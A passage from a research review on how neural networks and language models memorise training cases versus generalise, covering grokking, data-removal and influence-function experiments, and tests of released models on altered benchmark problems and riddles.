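A network that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which strings were in training, still has to choose where U goes (1 bit) and which of ten words fills each position:

1 + 6 · log₂(10) = 20.93 bits

The grammar alone therefore justifies a saving of 14.51 bits. Any further saving on the training strings must come from knowledge of those strings.

Memorizing the training strings can reduce the average number of bits needed for each by at most 1 more, because a network that had memorized all 1,000,000 would still need log₂(1,000,000) = 19.93 bits per string. The number of bits needed for held-out strings can rise without limit, because their probability can fall almost to zero.

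Wang and colleagues trained three transformers for 1,000,000 steps each, or about 128 passes through the training strings. Early on, the costs of training strings and held-out strings fell together towards 20.93 bits in all three. What happened next depended on size:

| Network | Training strings | Held-out strings | Training strings that cost less than a held-out string, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
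| 1 layer, width 8 | stayed near the baseline | stayed near the baseline | a little over 50% |
| 2 layers, width 32 | fell below it | rose above it | about 88% |
| 4 layers, width 64 | fell furthest below it | rose furthest above it | nearly 100% |

The largest network ended up assigning almost every training string a higher probability than the held-out strings, although the grammar makes both kinds equally likely. The pattern was the same in three runs with different training strings and starting weights.

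Capacity could explain the effect of size. Recording which half of the 100,000 combinations were in training takes about 100,000 bits. The dimensions above give the smallest network roughly 1,900 parameters and the largest 205,000. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the smallest network could store about 7,000 bits and the largest about 740,000.

Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that networks memorise until they are full and only then generalise. But Morris and colleagues compared networks trained on different amounts of data, while Wang and colleagues followed each network over time. Both sets of results could be right, since a network might generalise first and still end up memorising as much as it can hold.

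Wang and colleagues also studied how the networks represent words. Words in category M always came before words in N, and words in P before words in Q. The researchers gave the networks invented inputs between the average representation of the M words and that of the P words. Early in training, the networks predicted N words for inputs closer to the M average and Q words for inputs closer to the P average, and the predictions changed smoothly in between. In the largest network, this pattern disappeared during 500,000 steps of training, and even the M average no longer led it to predict N words. The network still predicted N words after real M words more often than chance, including in pairs it had not seen.

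The networks were trained without weight decay, a common method that continually shrinks the weights and tends to discourage memorisation. The later decline might have been smaller with it.

### Early memorisation in ordinary text

Memorisation can also begin early. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. They counted a passage as memorised if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

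The researchers compared 64 memorised passages with 64 others. The model with 1 billion parameters already predicted memorised passages better than the others after 256 steps if they occurred more than five times in training, and after 1,000 steps if they were rarer. By step 10,000, the model's first choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages, almost twice the figure for the others. Its score on a test of basic grammar first levelled off at about the same time.

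This suggests that a model can memorise before it generalises. But the passages the model eventually memorised may have been easier to predict from the start, which would explain part of the early difference.

Eichin and colleagues also estimated how training on other text affected each passage. It tended to overwrite what the model had learned about the frequently repeated passages, which may be why those needed repetition. It mostly left both the rare memorised passages and the unmemorised ones undisturbed, so distinctness alone does not explain why the model memorised the rare ones. When the model trained on a rare memorised passage, its weights changed more nearly in the direction that improved prediction of that passage than they did for an unmemorised one.

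### Generalisation long after memorisation

In some tasks, networks generalise only long after they have memorised the training cases. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. This arithmetic uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96, and a/b is the number you multiply by b to get a remainder of a after dividing by 97. For example, 5/2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102 = 97 + 5. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained on half of all the equations.

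The network got nearly all the training equations right in fewer than 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalising to new equations until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy on them became nearly perfect only after almost 1,000,000. Power and colleagues call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Similarity to stored cases is useless in this task. If two equations share one of the numbers on the left, their answers always differ unless both answers are 0. For example, knowing that 6/2 is 3 doesn't help with 5/2. A learner that copied the answers of equations with a shared symbol would therefore nearly always be wrong. In Wang and colleagues' language, replacing a word with another from the same category always gives a grammatical string, so similarity is a good guide. This difference may partly explain why the networks generalised so much sooner on that language.

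The delay depends on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues found that it typically occurred when the training set was barely large enough for generalisation. With more data, accuracy on training and new equations rose more closely together. In a related task, when 25% to 30% of the equations were used for training, removing another 1% of them increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%.

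In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) explain grokking as a race between memorisation and generalisation. They timed memorisation alone by training networks on random answers, which have no pattern to find. They timed generalisation by measuring how long networks took to reach 99% accuracy on new equations.

Small networks generalised without a delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the training set. Larger networks memorised much faster. According to the researchers' fitted curve, memorising a set of random answers takes about 3,100 passes if it fills half of the network's capacity, but only 37 if it fills a tenth. Once networks are large enough to memorise faster than they learn to generalise, they memorise first and generalise later.

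Song and Ye tested this explanation on ten versions of the task, each using a different prime number from 97 to 139. Ranking the versions by the network size at which the two times were equal gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988). But grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. The measured time to generalise may include some memorisation, so the measurements may not fully separate the two processes.

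Varma and colleagues had earlier proposed that a network memorises quickly, then moves to a general solution because weight decay favours solutions that need smaller weights. This can't explain every case, since Power and colleagues' best-known example used no weight decay.

A network that has learned to generalise may lose that ability with further training. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained networks for much longer than usual. On handwritten digits, accuracy on new images peaked after about 1 million steps and then fell to about 50% by 10 million, while training accuracy remained perfect. Weight decay reduced the fall.

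### How the number of cases changes the outcome

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found several of these patterns in one task by changing only the number of training cases. The cases were Markov chains, which move at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own set of probabilities. They trained a small transformer to predict the next state from the sequence so far.

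The network could predict the next state in two ways. It could count which states followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. Or it could identify which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's stored probabilities. The second method can work with a shorter sequence, but it fails on new chains.

| Training chains | Behaviour after the earliest stage of training |
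|---|---|
| fewer than about 94 | memorises the chains |
| about 94 to 7,000 | generalises to new chains, then memorises with longer training |
| more than about 7,000 | continues to generalise |

The upper boundary is an extrapolation from how much longer the networks took to memorise as the number of chains grew. Another method put it at about 5,000.

The lower boundary depends on a race between the counting method and memorisation, like the race Song and Ye describe. The network takes about as long to develop the counting method however many chains there are, but it takes longer to memorise more chains. Gibson and colleagues tested this by intervening in training. Slowing the development of the counting method roughly doubled the boundary, and speeding up memorisation raised it about tenfold. This is stronger evidence for a race than a correlation between the two times would be. The upper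 boundary seems to depend on how many tables the network can store and retrieve.

The researchers trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different starting weights. Some soon generalised, while others had not after 50,000 steps. So near the boundary, the training cases alone do not determine which method a network develops.

Gibson and colleagues also have unusually direct evidence that the memorising networks used stored cases. These networks condense a sequence into a list of numbers that indicates which training chain probably produced it. When the researchers replaced this list with one from a sequence produced by another chain, the network predicted using the other chain's probabilities. This comes close to meeting Hahn and Chater's requirement that a learner consult a stored representation.

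The networks relied on stored cases when there were few of them and on a general method when there were many, which resembles the human finding in direction. But speed and storage are enough to explain the networks' result, and distinctness probably isn't the reason for it. Each chain has 90 probabilities that can vary independently, so adding more random chains makes them only slightly easier to confuse.

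Diffusion models, which generate images or text by gradually removing noise, also tend to generalise before they memorise. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero and Sclocchi (2025) found that the time before memorisation begins is proportional to the number of training examples. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) trained models on between 2,048 and 16,384 small photographs. More photographs delayed memorisation, and larger models memorised sooner.

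Marion and Wu point out that a diffusion model cannot both fully memorise its training set and generalise, because a model that has fully memorised the set generates only copies. A classifier, by contrast, can memorise every training label and still do well on new items. Wang and colleagues' networks are more like diffusion models in this respect, because any probability they give to training strings is unavailable for other strings.

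### Why learning order can mislead

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, claim that language models learn abstractions before they learn about individual words. They followed GPT-2 small, an early language model, through training. In one comparison, they contrasted 35 verbs like "give" and "sell", which take a recipient after "to", with 36 verbs of motion like "go" and "walk", which take a place. For each verb, they recorded which words the model predicted after "to the".

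Differences between the two verb classes appeared about 50 training steps before differences between verbs of the same class. In another pair of classes, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Jian and Manning represented exemplar learning with a simple model that counted which words followed each verb. In that model, differences between individual verbs appeared first.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, answer this claim with simulated learners that can only memorise. These learners know nothing about classes, and what they observe about one verb never affects another. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, such a learner expects word t after a verb with probability

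P(t) = (times t has followed the verb + k) / (all words seen after the verb + 1,000k)

The constant k sets how strongly the learner keeps to its initial assumption that all words are equally likely. After one observation, a learner with k = 0.01 gives the observed word a 9% probability, while a learner with k = 1 gives it 0.2%. Houghton and Kapatsinski ran the simulation on many artificial sets of verbs and applied the same two kinds of measure as Jian and Manning did.

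| k | Class differences first | Verb differences first | Both at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 17% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 10% |

(In the remaining runs, neither kind of difference appeared.)

The order changes because only one of the two measures depends on the size of the distances. A class difference counts as soon as verbs are reliably closer to their own class than to the other. Differences between verbs of the same class count only once their average distance passes a fixed threshold. A high k makes all the distances smaller, so the average takes longer to reach the threshold.

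The order in which the differences appear is not evidence that GPT-2 learns abstractions first, because a learner with no abstractions can produce the same order. GPT-2 might still learn them first, and Houghton and Kapatsinski do not claim otherwise. Nosofsky and Johansen raise a similar objection to inferring a change in what people store from a change in how they answer. Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether a network's knowledge of a verb class can be separated from its knowledge of individual verbs, since part of what it learns about "give" is what "give" shares with "sell".

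Wang and colleagues' evidence is stronger because their networks succeeded on new combinations, which a pure memoriser could not do. But an exemplar learner can generalise by similarity. Suppose a learner already knows the categories and gives each grammatical string a probability in proportion to its total similarity to the stored training strings. Let s be the similarity that remains when two strings differ in one of their A to E words, with each further difference multiplying it by s again. The average costs, compared with the grammar baseline of 20.93 bits, are then approximately:

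| s | Saving on training strings | Extra cost of held-out strings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | less than 0.001 bits | less than 0.001 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.06 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.72 bits | 1.51 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.97 bits | 4.51 bits |

This learner uses stored cases throughout. If practice lowers s, as *Exemplar-based judgment or direct recall* suggests, it will still match the grammar baseline at first and then increasingly favour the training strings, as the larger networks did.

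The calculation assumes knowledge of the categories, so it does not explain how the networks learned them. But it means that a network at the baseline may still be relying on stored cases, and that a later departure from the baseline is not necessarily a change from rules to cases. Case removal would help distinguish the two explanations, because only the exemplar learner would give a held-out string a lower probability after retraining without the training strings closest to it.

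## Experiments that change the training data

A model that correctly answers 47 + 48 may have learned to add, or it may be relying on similar sums in its training data, such as 47 + 47 and 46 + 48. Finding those sums in the data does not show that the model needed them. The most direct test is to remove them, retrain the model and ask the same question. If nothing else has changed and the answer is now wrong, the removed cases made the difference. A model that has learned the rule should still answer correctly, if the remaining data support the rule.

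### A hole in the addition table

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, ran this test on language models that are now old. They fine-tuned GPT-2, meaning that they trained the existing model further, on five tasks:

- ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 99
- addition in base 9
- modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing by 113
- calculating a + 2b + 3
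- a word problem about working out how many rabbits and chickens are on a farm from their heads and legs.

When the researchers trained GPT-2 on a random 70% of the problems, it got all the others right. They then trained it on everything except a square block of 441 problems out of about 10,000. For addition, these were the problems in which both numbers were between 40 and 60. The model had more training data than before, but it failed on many problems inside the block, doing well near the edges and badly in the middle.

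Larger blocks produced more errors, and GPT-2 made none on a block with sides of 10. Errors still appeared in the block when Hu and colleagues used numbers up to 499 and enlarged the block in proportion, and when they repeated some training problems so that every number occurred equally often.

They found a similar pattern with examples in a prompt, which researchers can remove without retraining the model. GPT-3.5 received ten worked examples of base-9 addition, five of which differed from the test problem by one digit. On all 14 test problems, those five contributed more to its accuracy than five random examples did. But the researchers chose problems on which examples helped a lot, so the result may not be typical.

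Hu and colleagues conclude that the models reason from cases. They accept that following a rule also requires remembering some facts. To add 42 and 57 digit by digit, for example, a person has to know that 2 + 7 and 4 + 5 are both 9. The researchers call such facts "unit rules", and count a model as rule-based if it needs only a finite set of them, which a training set of reasonable size can easily cover.

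By that definition, one of their results looks more rule-based than they say. They trained some models to write out every step of an addition. These models could do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, a step that happened to be missing from the training examples. A training set could easily cover every such step, since there are only 200 ways to combine two digits with a carry of 0 or 1.

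The researchers also tried teaching the rule explicitly. They put a short program for column addition in the prompt and trained models to recite each line and carry it out. After 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 got more than 95% of 12-digit additions right. Llama-2-7B, a smaller model trained on many more examples, scored 91.1% on nine-digit additions, compared with less than 40% when trained only to write out the steps. Removing the program from the prompt made little difference as long as the model still recited the lines, but accuracy fell a lot when it didn't recite them.

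Like the sheet of paper in the Builder task, this shows what a learner can do with a rule it is given, but not how the model decides without one.

### Missing cases or a poorly determined rule

The block from 40 to 60 includes all 400 problems in which both numbers are in the forties or fifties. Removing it took away the closest cases and every example of those pairs of tens digits. A block with sides of 10 and the same centre would leave 279 of the 400 problems in training, including some with each pair. GPT-2's perfect score on the smaller block could mean that close enough cases remained, as Hu and colleagues suggest, or that the training data now covered every pair of tens digits. The better performance near the edges favours the first explanation, at least for models that gave the answer directly.

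The researchers trained a Llama model from scratch on base-9 addition, and its errors favour the second. It usually failed when both numbers had 4 as their hundreds digit, and every such problem was in the removed block. It answered 500 instead of 800 for 400 + 400, 501 for 400 + 401, and 502 for 400 + 402, so only the unfamiliar hundreds column was wrong. The model had not learned that digits add in the same way in every column, but it was not copying the answer to a neighbouring problem either.

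*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) separates missing cases from missing evidence more cleanly. Gray trained small transformers to predict how a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes from one step to the next. In the simplest version, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the cells in the group made up of itself and its two neighbors are 1. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray withheld the answer for one of them throughout training.

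Similarity points to the wrong answer in this task. The pattern 110 gives 0, but the three patterns that differ from it in one cell (010, 100 and 111) all give 1. If each differing cell multiplies similarity by s, the generalised context model with equal attention gives the right answer with probability

P(correct) = 3s² / (3s + 3s² + s³)

This is 32% at s = 0.5 and never exceeds 43%. Gray proves that several other similarity-based methods must also fail.

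The training data can still reveal the withheld answer indirectly. If the network predicts several steps ahead, a wrong value at one step leads to wrong predictions for neighbouring cells at the next, where the network does receive feedback. The missing answer can therefore be worked out from two steps of data, though not from one.

In the three-cell task, 8 of 80 training runs did succeed within 50 passes through the data, and 47 of 60 succeeded when Gray trained longer on patterns that had failed at first. The indirect evidence mattered in a five-cell version with 8 of the 32 patterns withheld. Networks that predicted several steps ahead averaged 96.7% on the withheld patterns, while those that predicted only one step averaged 63.1%, about what they would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

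Both groups lacked the same cases, so a gap in a model's knowledge is not enough to show that it decides by remembered cases. Researchers also have to show that the remaining data determine the answer. Gray's results prove that transformers can go beyond similarity, but they don't prove that transformers usually do.

Results from larger models also complicate Hu and colleagues' conclusion. When they fine-tuned a pretrained Llama-2-7B instead of training from scratch, they found no clear hole in base-9 addition, though one appeared when they replaced the digits with letters. GPT-3.5 got 97.5% of problems right inside a held-out block that covered 18.5% of all problems, compared with nearly 100% under a random split. The middle of that block was 150 away from the nearest training problem. Hu and colleagues suggest that stronger models can use more distant cases. If so, the case-based account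 is hard to test, because any success could come from cases further away. The models' original training data, which the researchers did not control, may also have included base-9 addition.

The same ambiguity affects later work. *Reasoning is Periodicity?* (2025) uses the removed block to judge whether a modified transformer has learned rules. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025) removes a rule from the training data for a set of visual puzzles. One model scored 92.6% on puzzles like those in training and 47.0% on different ones. The study attributes such gaps to memorised patterns, but a perfect rule learner would also struggle with a rule that was missing from its training data.

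A better test would remove the same number of close cases in two ways, one where the remaining cases still determine the rule well and one where they do not. None of these experiments varied distinctness either.

### Measuring the effect of one case

The with-and-without score for memorisation, described at the start, also works for new items if researchers measure accuracy on the new item rather than the removed case. Training a separate model without each case would take far too much computation. Researchers can instead train many models on random halves of the data and use all of them to measure every case, since each case will be in about half of the training sets. The result is still noisy. With 256 models and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error for one training case and one new item is about 6 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 10,000 models.

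Removing a group of related cases takes less compute and is often more informative. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, one model with the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern and the other without them. One pattern concerned words like "anymore", which need a negative: "I'm not playing anymore" is fine, but "I'm playing anymore" is not. The model trained on all the text picked the correct sentence 86% of the time, compared with 54%, close to chance, for the model trained without the relevant sentences.

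Facts were harder to remove. The researchers took out every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many sentences that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts that Wikipedia supported fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model trained on all the text got about 660 of these facts right. The model trained on the reduced text got 261 of those wrong, but got some right that the first model had missed.

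About 60% of the known facts therefore survived the removal of their most obvious source. These answers could not have come from a rule in the usual sense, because no rule gives the birthplace of an arbitrary person. The filter may have missed some mentions, or the model may have guessed well from related facts. An answer that stays the same after researchers remove the relevant cases is not always evidence of a rule, particularly when they cannot be sure they found all of them. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained only one pair of models for each amount of data, so some of the gains and losses may be chance.

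### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a case from a single trained model. The usual formula is

I(x, z) = g(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(x)

Here g(x) is the gradient for the training case x, which describes how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect the model's error on x. The gradient for the test item, g(z), does the same for z. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on x also reduces the error on z. The matrix H describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change. Its inverse gives more importance to directions in which the weights can change without greatly increasing the error on the rest of the data.

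The formula assumes that training has reached a stable minimum, which is rarely true of neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets the result as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of how retraining without that sentence would change the model. H is also far too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

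*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with the effects of actual removals on a small task with 1,024 training examples. Fifty of the examples were removed one at a time, and each removal was repeated with 50 random seeds. LoRIF's ranking of the examples by estimated influence had a correlation of 0.40 with their ranking by measured effect, compared with 0.36 for an earlier method, LoGRA. The estimates are somewhat informative, but too weak to establish that one particular answer depended on one particular case.

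Researchers can calculate exact scores for the influence of training data if they can trace the whole training run backwards. *MAGIC* (2025) uses this method to predict the effect of changing the training data almost perfectly. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such calculation per question is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data. But *MathaMAGICal* (2026) cautions that the scores describe only the run they come from, and that the ranking of training examples may differ for a model trained with another seed. An exact score can therefore explain what one model did without showing how the training data generally affect models.

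The approximate methods now need much less computation than they once did. Li and colleagues applied theirs to Apertus-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, which they describe as the first reusable application at that scale. After processing all the examples once, they needed about 1.3 terabytes of storage and 14 minutes to answer 1,000 queries. They did not cover the much larger pretraining data. Because they could not check the results by retraining, they tested whether one more training step on the highest-ranked examples made the model's answer more likely.

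For pretraining, *STRIDE* (2026) checked its estimates against models trained on 256 subsets of the data, at each of four model sizes up to 1.38 billion parameters. Its method took 9.9 hours on the largest model.

Even a good estimate of one training case's influence can miss a model's reliance on many similar cases. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When a single document stated a fact, a method called TRAK found it about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated it, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. The rate for another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. For invented rules about sorting objects by their attributes, no standard gradient-based method found more than 32% of the right documents.

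Much of this failure came from averaging over whole documents, in which only a few words carried the fact. Using only the highest-scoring words and a different measure of error raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. But redundancy also affects removal, as in the earlier example of a learner with ten similar stored cases. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) notes that each case matters less as the training set grows, so removing a small part of the set has little effect.

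High influence scores are also ambiguous. Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact. With the method they found most consistent, 19% mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. Related grammatical constructions also ranked highly. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". Such sentences may have taught the model a general pattern, or the model may have used them as similar cases, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

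### Using memorised facts in new ways

Memorised material can also be the input to a more general process. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) first made language models memorise invented facts in which a new symbol stood for the relation between two people but gave no hint of its meaning. For example, a model learned "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] stood for "mother". The dataset had 100 facts for each of five relations.

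The researchers then trained the models on ordinary questions about some of the facts, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" In their main experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B saw 50 facts per relation as questions, once each, with a single wording of the question. Its average accuracy on other wordings rose from 36% to 76%. It also answered questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese when the training included ten English wordings.

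More memorisation beforehand made this second stage work better, as the results for facts about authors show:

| Passes through the facts in the first stage | Accuracy with the meaningless symbol | Accuracy with new wordings after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

Between 6 and 10 passes, accuracy on new wordings improved even though accuracy with the symbol was already perfect. After 10 passes, eight rounds of training on one fact with one question were enough to reach 75%.

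The model could not have inferred who Gene Finley's mother was from a general pattern, so each answer depended on one stored fact. But the model had also learned something general about the symbol, which it applied to facts it had never seen in question form. Removing the Gene Finley fact from the first stage should eliminate that answer and leave the others unchanged. Someone who ran only this experiment would find that the answer depended completely on a stored case, and could miss what the model had learned about the symbol.

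The results also differ from exemplar-based generalisation, because the model retrieved an old fact through a new question rather than classifying a new person by likeness to a remembered one. More demanding uses of the facts worked less well. After training on some reversed facts, the model correctly answered 26% of reversed questions about mothers, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Combining two facts succeeded 36% of the time after 20 passes of memorisation, but only 14% after 15 passes or none.

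A model can generalise in this way even when the new meaning is false. Wu and colleagues trained a model on 50 statements that reinterpreted "A is the mother of B" as "A is abusing B". The model extended the accusation to the other 50 pairs, while still answering the original questions correctly. Feldman's theory explains why a learner may need to store rare facts, but it does not explain how later training will affect the learner's use of them.

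### Repetition, instances and exceptions

*LECAT* varies how the training text presents a category. It trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch on simple children's stories, plus stories about two invented categories: "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. Some versions of the training data repeated the general statement about the category. Others described individual members, gave exceptions, or mentioned circumstances that made the feature more or less likely.

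The researchers then measured how strongly the model expected the feature in different contexts. "Pezzdens with new engines" should lead it to expect "fast" more than "pezzdens" alone does, and "pezzdens with old engines" should lead it to expect "fast" less. An irrelevant detail, as in "blue pezzdens", should not increase the expectation. The table shows how often the models passed all four comparisons on average, and how often they passed the one with an irrelevant detail.

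| Added stories | Average of four comparisons | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of all types | 51% | 62% |
| Same mixture, from easy to hard | 49% | 46% |
| Relevant circumstances only | 49% | 35% |
| Repetition only | 47% | 90% |
| Individual members only | 45% | 56% |
| Exceptions only | about 40% | 17% |

Repetition scores highest in the last column, but a model that had memorised only the sentence "pezzdens are fast" would also pass that comparison. It would give "fast" a higher probability after the familiar words than after "blue pezzdens", without having generalised. When a circumstance favoured the feature, the model trained with repetition gave the feature a higher probability only 3% of the time. Training on relevant circumstances raised this to 62%.

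The researchers also tested released models on 199 real pairs, such as lemons and yellow. In the Pythia and OLMo 3 families, larger models did no better overall. Pairs that often appeared in the training text as plain generalisations tended to score lower, but the correlations were weak (between −0.04 and −0.14) and none was statistically reliable.

The experiment on invented categories is better evidence that the form of the text matters, because the researchers controlled what each model saw. But the best mixture passed an average of only 51% of the comparisons, and random answers would pass half, so this result is not evidence of flexible knowledge. The reported uncertainty comes from successive copies of a model during training, not from independent runs, and there were only two invented categories. The researchers also changed whole types of story at once. To find out whether a model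 judged blue pezzdens by their likeness to particular pezzdens, they would have to remove the stories about the most similar ones and retrain it.

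## Tests of released language models with altered and new problems

The companies behind the leading language models publish little about their training data, so outside researchers cannot remove cases and retrain, or look up which training case is closest to a question. But they can change a problem so well known that the model almost certainly saw it in training, and check whether the answer changes as it should.

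Closed training data also make ordinary test scores hard to interpret. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and once its questions and answers are on the web, they can end up in the training data of later models. Researchers call this contamination. A model's score on a contaminated benchmark partly reflects how well it remembers those questions and answers.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, altered a children's problem about two cars that start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The original question is when they will meet, and the answer is 300/130, or about 2.3 hours. The table compares their change (last row) with two milder ones.

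| What changes | New version | Correct answer | Is the remembered answer right? | Is the remembered method right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | lorries, not cars | 2.3 hours | yes | yes |
| Numbers | 390 km apart | 3 hours | no | yes |
| Logic | they drive in opposite directions | never | no | no |

Only changing the logic of a problem produces a fully conflicting item, because anything the model might remember about the original leads to a wrong answer. Changing the numbers can reveal that a model is repeating the old answer, but not that it is remembering the method and applying it to the new numbers. Changing the names produces an agreeing item, so a lower score shows only that the model depends on familiar wording.

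Researchers can also write new problems that are as difficult as the old ones but have no close match in the training data. If a model scores lower on the new problems, the difference shows how much familiarity raised its old score, but not how the model reaches its answers on either set.

### New problems, names and numbers

Several early studies found that familiarity with a problem affected models' scores. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems designed to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. Some models scored lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time lost little. Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by turning GSM8K problems into templates and filling them with different names and numbers. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) reports that changing the numbers lowered performance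 by about 4%.

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) describes a similar test with "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying from what each person says. The researchers changed one person's statement so that the puzzle had a different solution but was roughly as difficult. As with problems that have new numbers, a remembered answer would be wrong, but a remembered method would still work because the changed puzzle requires the same kind of reasoning.

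Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, tested 18 models on 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a benchmark of American school competition problems. They also wrote two altered versions of each problem. The simple version usually had new numbers and could be solved by the same method, while the hard version needed a different method.

MATH is split into training and test problems. The test problems can roughly substitute for new problems of matched difficulty, although they are also on the web. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

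| Model | Training part: original | Training part: simple change | Test part: original | Test part: simple change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| o1-mini | 94% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, seems to have memorised many of the training problems, since it could solve few of the others. o1-mini, a stronger model, shows no sign of this. But its result doesn't show that it used rules, because a remembered method would also have worked on the simple versions.

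Newer models also lose little accuracy when names or numbers change. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, and its answers to 1.8% of problems went from right to wrong.

Small gaps like this could be due to chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on different tries. Researchers can check by counting the problems that go from wrong to right, because random variation should produce about as many of those as changes from right to wrong. Haiku's figures imply that about 5 of the 1,000 pairs of problems (0.5%) went from wrong to right and 18 went from right to wrong. If the pairs were independent, chance alone would produce such an uneven split only about 1% of the time. The effect is therefore probably real, but it involves very few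 problems.

In *MathAdv* (2026), mathematicians rewrote theorem-proving problems in equivalent forms. When a model solved only one version of a problem, that version was more often the original for most models, and always the original for two of them.

Other results are too small to interpret. *Magenta* (2026) reworded problems from the 2026 AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year. The accuracy of K2-Horizon-375B fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a difference of one problem. Rewording also left all the answers the same, so a model that had memorised the answers could still have given them. The paper acknowledges that changing the numbers would be a stronger test.

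Even a large drop in accuracy on altered problems may have little to do with memory. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested eight models on AIME problems whose text had been mechanically changed in 13 ways. Most of the leading models still did well, but Claude refused to answer many of the altered prompts. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. The mathematics had not changed, and a refusal to answer scrambled text is not evidence that a model relies on stored cases.

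### The same wording with different logic

Accuracy has fallen much further in tests that change the logic of the problems. Yan and colleagues wrote 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level. In each pair, a small wording change made the original solution useless. They asked each model every question five times.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, used 30 well-known riddles in English. In one, the solver must explain how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so the days add up and there is no trick. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave the same riddles to 100 people.

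| Study | Who answered | Original | Altered logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% |
| Yan and colleagues | o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | o1-mini | 94.3% | 78.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 78.1% |
| Fascendini and colleagues | nine models, on average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Fascendini and colleagues | people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

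All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, by more than chance could plausibly explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance fell the least. Claude Opus 4.6's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell the most, so the problem was not confined to weak or old models. But the researchers asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation and did not use extended reasoning modes, so the results concern quick answers. Extended reasoning did not help much on Yan and colleagues' altered problems, though they tested models from early 2025 or before.

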